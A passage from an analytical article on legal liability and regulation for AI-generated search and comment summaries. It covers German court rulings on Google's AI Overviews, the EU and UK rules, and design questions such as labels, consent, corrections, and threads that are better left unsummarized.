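The publishers lost on two points. One was their request to ban a claim about unethical selling that appeared in neither overview, although readers might have inferred it. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court would ban an inference only if the text made it inevitable. A summary that misleads through tone or omission would therefore be much harder to challenge than one that states something false.

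The ruling is preliminary. Google told The Decoder that it was reviewing the decision and that most overviews are accurate (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in mid-June that Google was set to appeal, but no appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December.

### A different view in Berlin

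Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich position. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, though it dismissed the case because the overview was not false. That same month, a Hamburg court applied similar principles to a statement a chatbot had made up. A higher court in Hamm reached a related result in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

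The Berlin judgment of 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026), departs from this pattern. A perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode named its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. The court rejected the claim. It found that a reasonably attentive user sees these texts as summaries of other people's pages, not as Google's own content, and that Google doesn't control what they contain.

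The two outcomes are compatible, because under trademark law the question was whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and the dispute was not about invented facts. But the courts disagree about whether Google makes the content of a summary its own.

The Berlin court's view of control is only partly convincing, because Google chooses the model, the instructions and the method for selecting sources, even though it may not choose the words of a particular summary. In the test of Grok described earlier, one line in X's instructions accounted for most of a political slant.

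Still, there are good arguments for limiting liability. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works. It warns that making companies liable for every generated answer could lead them to restrict content too much. A summary of a hotel's reviews might then leave out an accurate complaint about food poisoning, because the hotel could sue over it and no guest would sue if it were missing. Summaries of reviews already tend to be more positive than the reviews, and fear of lawsuits could make this worse.

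The Munich court left open whether a company must check a summary before anyone complains, and much depends on the answer. Suppose a company publishes a million summaries a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all in advance would take more than 10,000 full-time staff. If 2 percent were wrong and one wrong summary in a hundred led to a complaint, the company would receive 200 complaints a day. At half an hour each, 13 people could handle them. Some people would also complain about accurate summaries, but even ten times as many complaints would be manageable.

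Software could check summaries in advance more cheaply, but a checker with FaithJudge's accuracy would block about 130,000 sound summaries a day. A duty to investigate complaints thoroughly is therefore much more practical than a duty to prevent every error. The Munich court went further than earlier rulings here too, by not limiting that duty to obvious violations. Grünecker thinks this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than whose statement a summary is.

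### Could a platform be liable for a comment summary?

Neither case involved a comment thread, but the Munich court's reasoning could apply to one. Suppose a commenter asks whether a councillor's brother owns the company that will repave the main street, and the summary states that the brother owns it, which nobody in the thread claimed. By the court's logic, the platform made that statement, and the councillor could demand that the platform stop repeating it.

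The outcome is less clear if a commenter made the false accusation and the summary repeated it accurately. The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects a platform from liability for users' posts until it learns that they are illegal. The Munich court's main argument would not apply, because the summary would add no new claim. But the platform would have picked one comment out of a thousand and repeated it, perhaps above the whole thread. Adding "one commenter alleged" would be more accurate but might not fully protect the platform, since the Munich injunction bars Google from spreading the claims as well as from asserting them.

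In the earlier example, the summary turned Pete's sarcasm into support. He would have a better chance of a remedy if it named him, because EU data protection law lets people demand the correction of inaccurate personal data. The Munich publishers couldn't use that law because they are companies. If the summary attributed the remark to "one commenter", Pete would probably have no claim, although readers would get the same false idea of the discussion.

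### Which EU and UK rules reach comment summaries?

| Measure | Timing | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Start date of 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted | Some comment summaries, depending on the subject |
| EU Digital Services Act | In full effect since February 2024 | Comment summaries on the largest platforms, through their duty to assess risks |
| UK conduct requirement for Google | Compliance due by 3 December 2026, page-level opt-outs three months later | Google's search summaries, including those that use forum pages |
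| EU antitrust investigation of Google | Opened in December 2025, with no deadline | Google's search summaries |

The AI Act requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect, which helps researchers more than readers. Separately, anyone who publishes generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that a machine generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This disclosure rule could well cover a summary of comments on a street closure, but probably not a summary of jokes about a bobcat.

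These duties concern where a text came from, not whether it is accurate, so a summary that left out every opponent of the closure could comply by carrying a label. The Act also gave the Munich publishers little help, because the court found that it let them only complain to a regulator.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their services might harm civic discussion, among other risks, and to reduce serious risks. These duties could cover a summarizer that regularly hides minority opinions, even when no single summary is unlawful. But the law sets no standard for how much of a thread a summary must represent, and each company makes the first assessment of its own product.

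### The UK's opt-out from Google's summaries

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has taken the most specific action on search summaries. In October 2025, because of Google's power in search, it gave the company a legal status that lets the CMA set rules for Google alone. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features without being ranked lower in ordinary search results. Google must also credit sources clearly and accurately and give publishers figures on how often users see and click links to their content.

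Google objected to letting publishers withhold individual pages, arguing that this would require costly repeated visits to websites and make its service inconsistent for users. The CMA replied that it had seen no evidence of extra visits and that Google already offers similar controls for other purposes. Google also complained that the requirement would burden it more than its AI rivals, which is true because the rule binds only Google.

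Publishers did not get everything they wanted either. Some had asked the CMA to make Google get their consent first, and others wanted separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA kept the opt-out because it considered copyright a separate matter for the government and worried that too many settings would make the controls hard to use.

A publisher may also gain little by opting out alone. PPC Land cites research finding that clicks on top-ranking pages fall by 34.5 percent when an AI Overview appears. Suppose ten news sites cover the same story, and each would get 100 clicks without an overview. With one, each gets about 65, plus perhaps a few from the overview's links. If one site opts out, Google can still write the overview from the other nine, so that site still gets about 65 clicks but loses any from the links. It gets back to 100 only if enough of the others opt out too.

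Opting out is more useful for a site that has information no other site has, such as the only report of a council meeting, because Google would have no other source to summarize.

Publishers have been cautious about opting out of Google's AI search. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported in November that some wanted to see the figures before deciding. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that publishers who sign new deals with Google can't opt out at all. The CMA acknowledges concerns about publishers' bargaining position and may take further measures on fair payment. Google plans to offer the opt-out controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

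The European Commission is investigating similar complaints. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commission suspects Google of gaining an unfair advantage by using publishers' content without paying them or letting them refuse. The European Publishers Council filed its own complaint in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026).

The UK rule could also affect forums. *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA's one-page guide, defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so Reddit could withhold its pages from Google's summaries. The controls also work for directories (sections of a website), so Reddit could probably withhold a single community. Reddit would make that choice, not the community's moderators or commenters. The rule also doesn't cover summaries that Reddit writes itself.

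### Labels, links and counts

Almost everybody supports labels on automated summaries, which are accurate and easy to add. But the experiments above suggest that labels do little to protect readers from a slanted summary. In the Munich case, the court held Google liable even though the text appeared under the German heading for "AI Overview". The court also noted that nothing in the text warned of possible errors. A clear warning might have weakened that argument, but the false claims would still have been Google's.

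Links to the comments behind a summary are more useful, even though few readers follow them, because one reader who finds an error can report it for everyone. In Munich, the links helped the publishers show that no source had made the claims. But a link can send thousands of strangers to one person's offhand remark. A platform could reduce that risk by linking to several comments for each point and letting people remove links to their own comments.

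A summary could also state how many comments the system read. With the label "Based on 9 of 266 posts", Weibo's users would have known how little of the discussion they were getting. Adding it would take almost no work, since the system already has the number. A company might still resist, because the number would make its product look less thorough.

Unlike the percentages of agreement that led readers to conform to the majority, such a count describes the summary rather than the commenters' opinions. Nobody seems to have tested how readers respond to it. The count should also come with an explanation of how the system chose the comments.

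### Whose consent?

Facebook's comment summaries are on by default. The person who wrote a post appears to decide whether the replies are summarized, and commenters have no say when they reply to other people's posts.

Platforms have a serious argument for such defaults. Most people never change their settings, so a summarizer that needed every commenter's permission would have almost nothing to summarize. The comments are often public already, and summaries save readers time.

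Letting commenters opt out can also distort the summary. Suppose half of the 30 opponents of the street closure opt out, along with six of the 60 supporters and none of the ten people who prefer weekends. Of the 79 comments the system can still read, 68 percent support the closure, up from 60 percent, and 19 percent oppose it, down from 30 percent. The people who most distrust the platform would lose the most influence over how it describes them. A platform that offers this choice should at least state how many comments are missing.

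Community-wide consent avoids some of these problems. In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, halted a two-week trial of machine-written article summaries after many volunteer editors objected. The Foundation wanted to make difficult articles easier to read. Readers had to opt in, and a label marked the summaries as unverified. Editors feared that errors would damage Wikipedia's reputation and that a machine's text would appear above work they had written and checked together.

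The Foundation had a reasonable case, given how well machine-written summaries did against Wikipedia in Karell's memory tests. But Wikipedia depends on the unpaid work of its editors, who would have had to deal with the errors. If enough of them left, there would be less to summarize. A trial in which editors could correct or reject each summary might have satisfied both sides better.

Reddit Reviews raises a similar problem because volunteers moderate many of the communities whose comments it uses. A page that reduces those comments to "positive" or "negative" gives companies a reason to plant favorable ones, which moderators would have to find and remove. Reddit can fairly reply that shoppers already search its threads for advice and can follow the links to read the original comments. But volunteers would still do much of the extra work that Reddit's product creates. Letting each community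 decide whether to take part would be fairer, though the product would then cover fewer opinions.

### Correcting a text that keeps changing

A newspaper's correction to an article stays in place, but Google generates its overviews anew for each search, so a false claim can disappear and later return. In Munich, Google pointed out that the disputed text no longer appeared. Newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still issued the injunction, because nothing reliably prevented the system from making the same claims again.

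A company therefore has to block the false claim in every version of the summary, not just one, and then run the search many times to check. If the claim still appeared in a quarter of all versions, ten test runs would miss it about 6 percent of the time. For a comment thread, the company could keep the corrected summary until there are enough new comments to justify another one.

People also need a way to report errors and get an answer. The UK rule requires Google to explain how publishers can flag wrong or missing credits. Publishers wanted a special complaints process for this, but the CMA was not convinced it was necessary. The Munich publishers' experience suggests it might be. They used the form Google had told them to use, and 22 days after their first complaint Google was still asking for information.

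Commenters need a quicker way to get errors corrected, since most people stop reading a thread within days. A button marked "this misstates my comment" would help, and the platform could hide the summary while it checks the complaint. Some users would press the button to hide an accurate summary they disliked. To limit this, the platform could hide only the disputed sentence, and only when the complaint came from someone whose comment the system had used.

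### Threads without a summary

Some threads are better without a summary. Six comments of 30 words each take less than a minute to read, so a summary saves almost no time. It can also make one person's opinion look like a trend. YouTube already limits its comment topics to large comment sections, and readers would lose very little if other sites set a similar minimum.

Bitterly divided threads are a harder case. Summaries tend to represent them less well, but many readers would rather not read these threads in full because they are long and unpleasant. Without a summary, those readers would see whichever angry comments the platform put at the top.

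A ban on summarizing such threads would also be easy to abuse. Software would have to decide which threads were too hostile, so a small group could remove an unwelcome summary by posting insults. Replacing the summary with a few quoted comments from each side and a link to the rest would be safer. Readers would then see the anger in people's own words, and nobody would have to decide whether "residents are divided" described it fairly.
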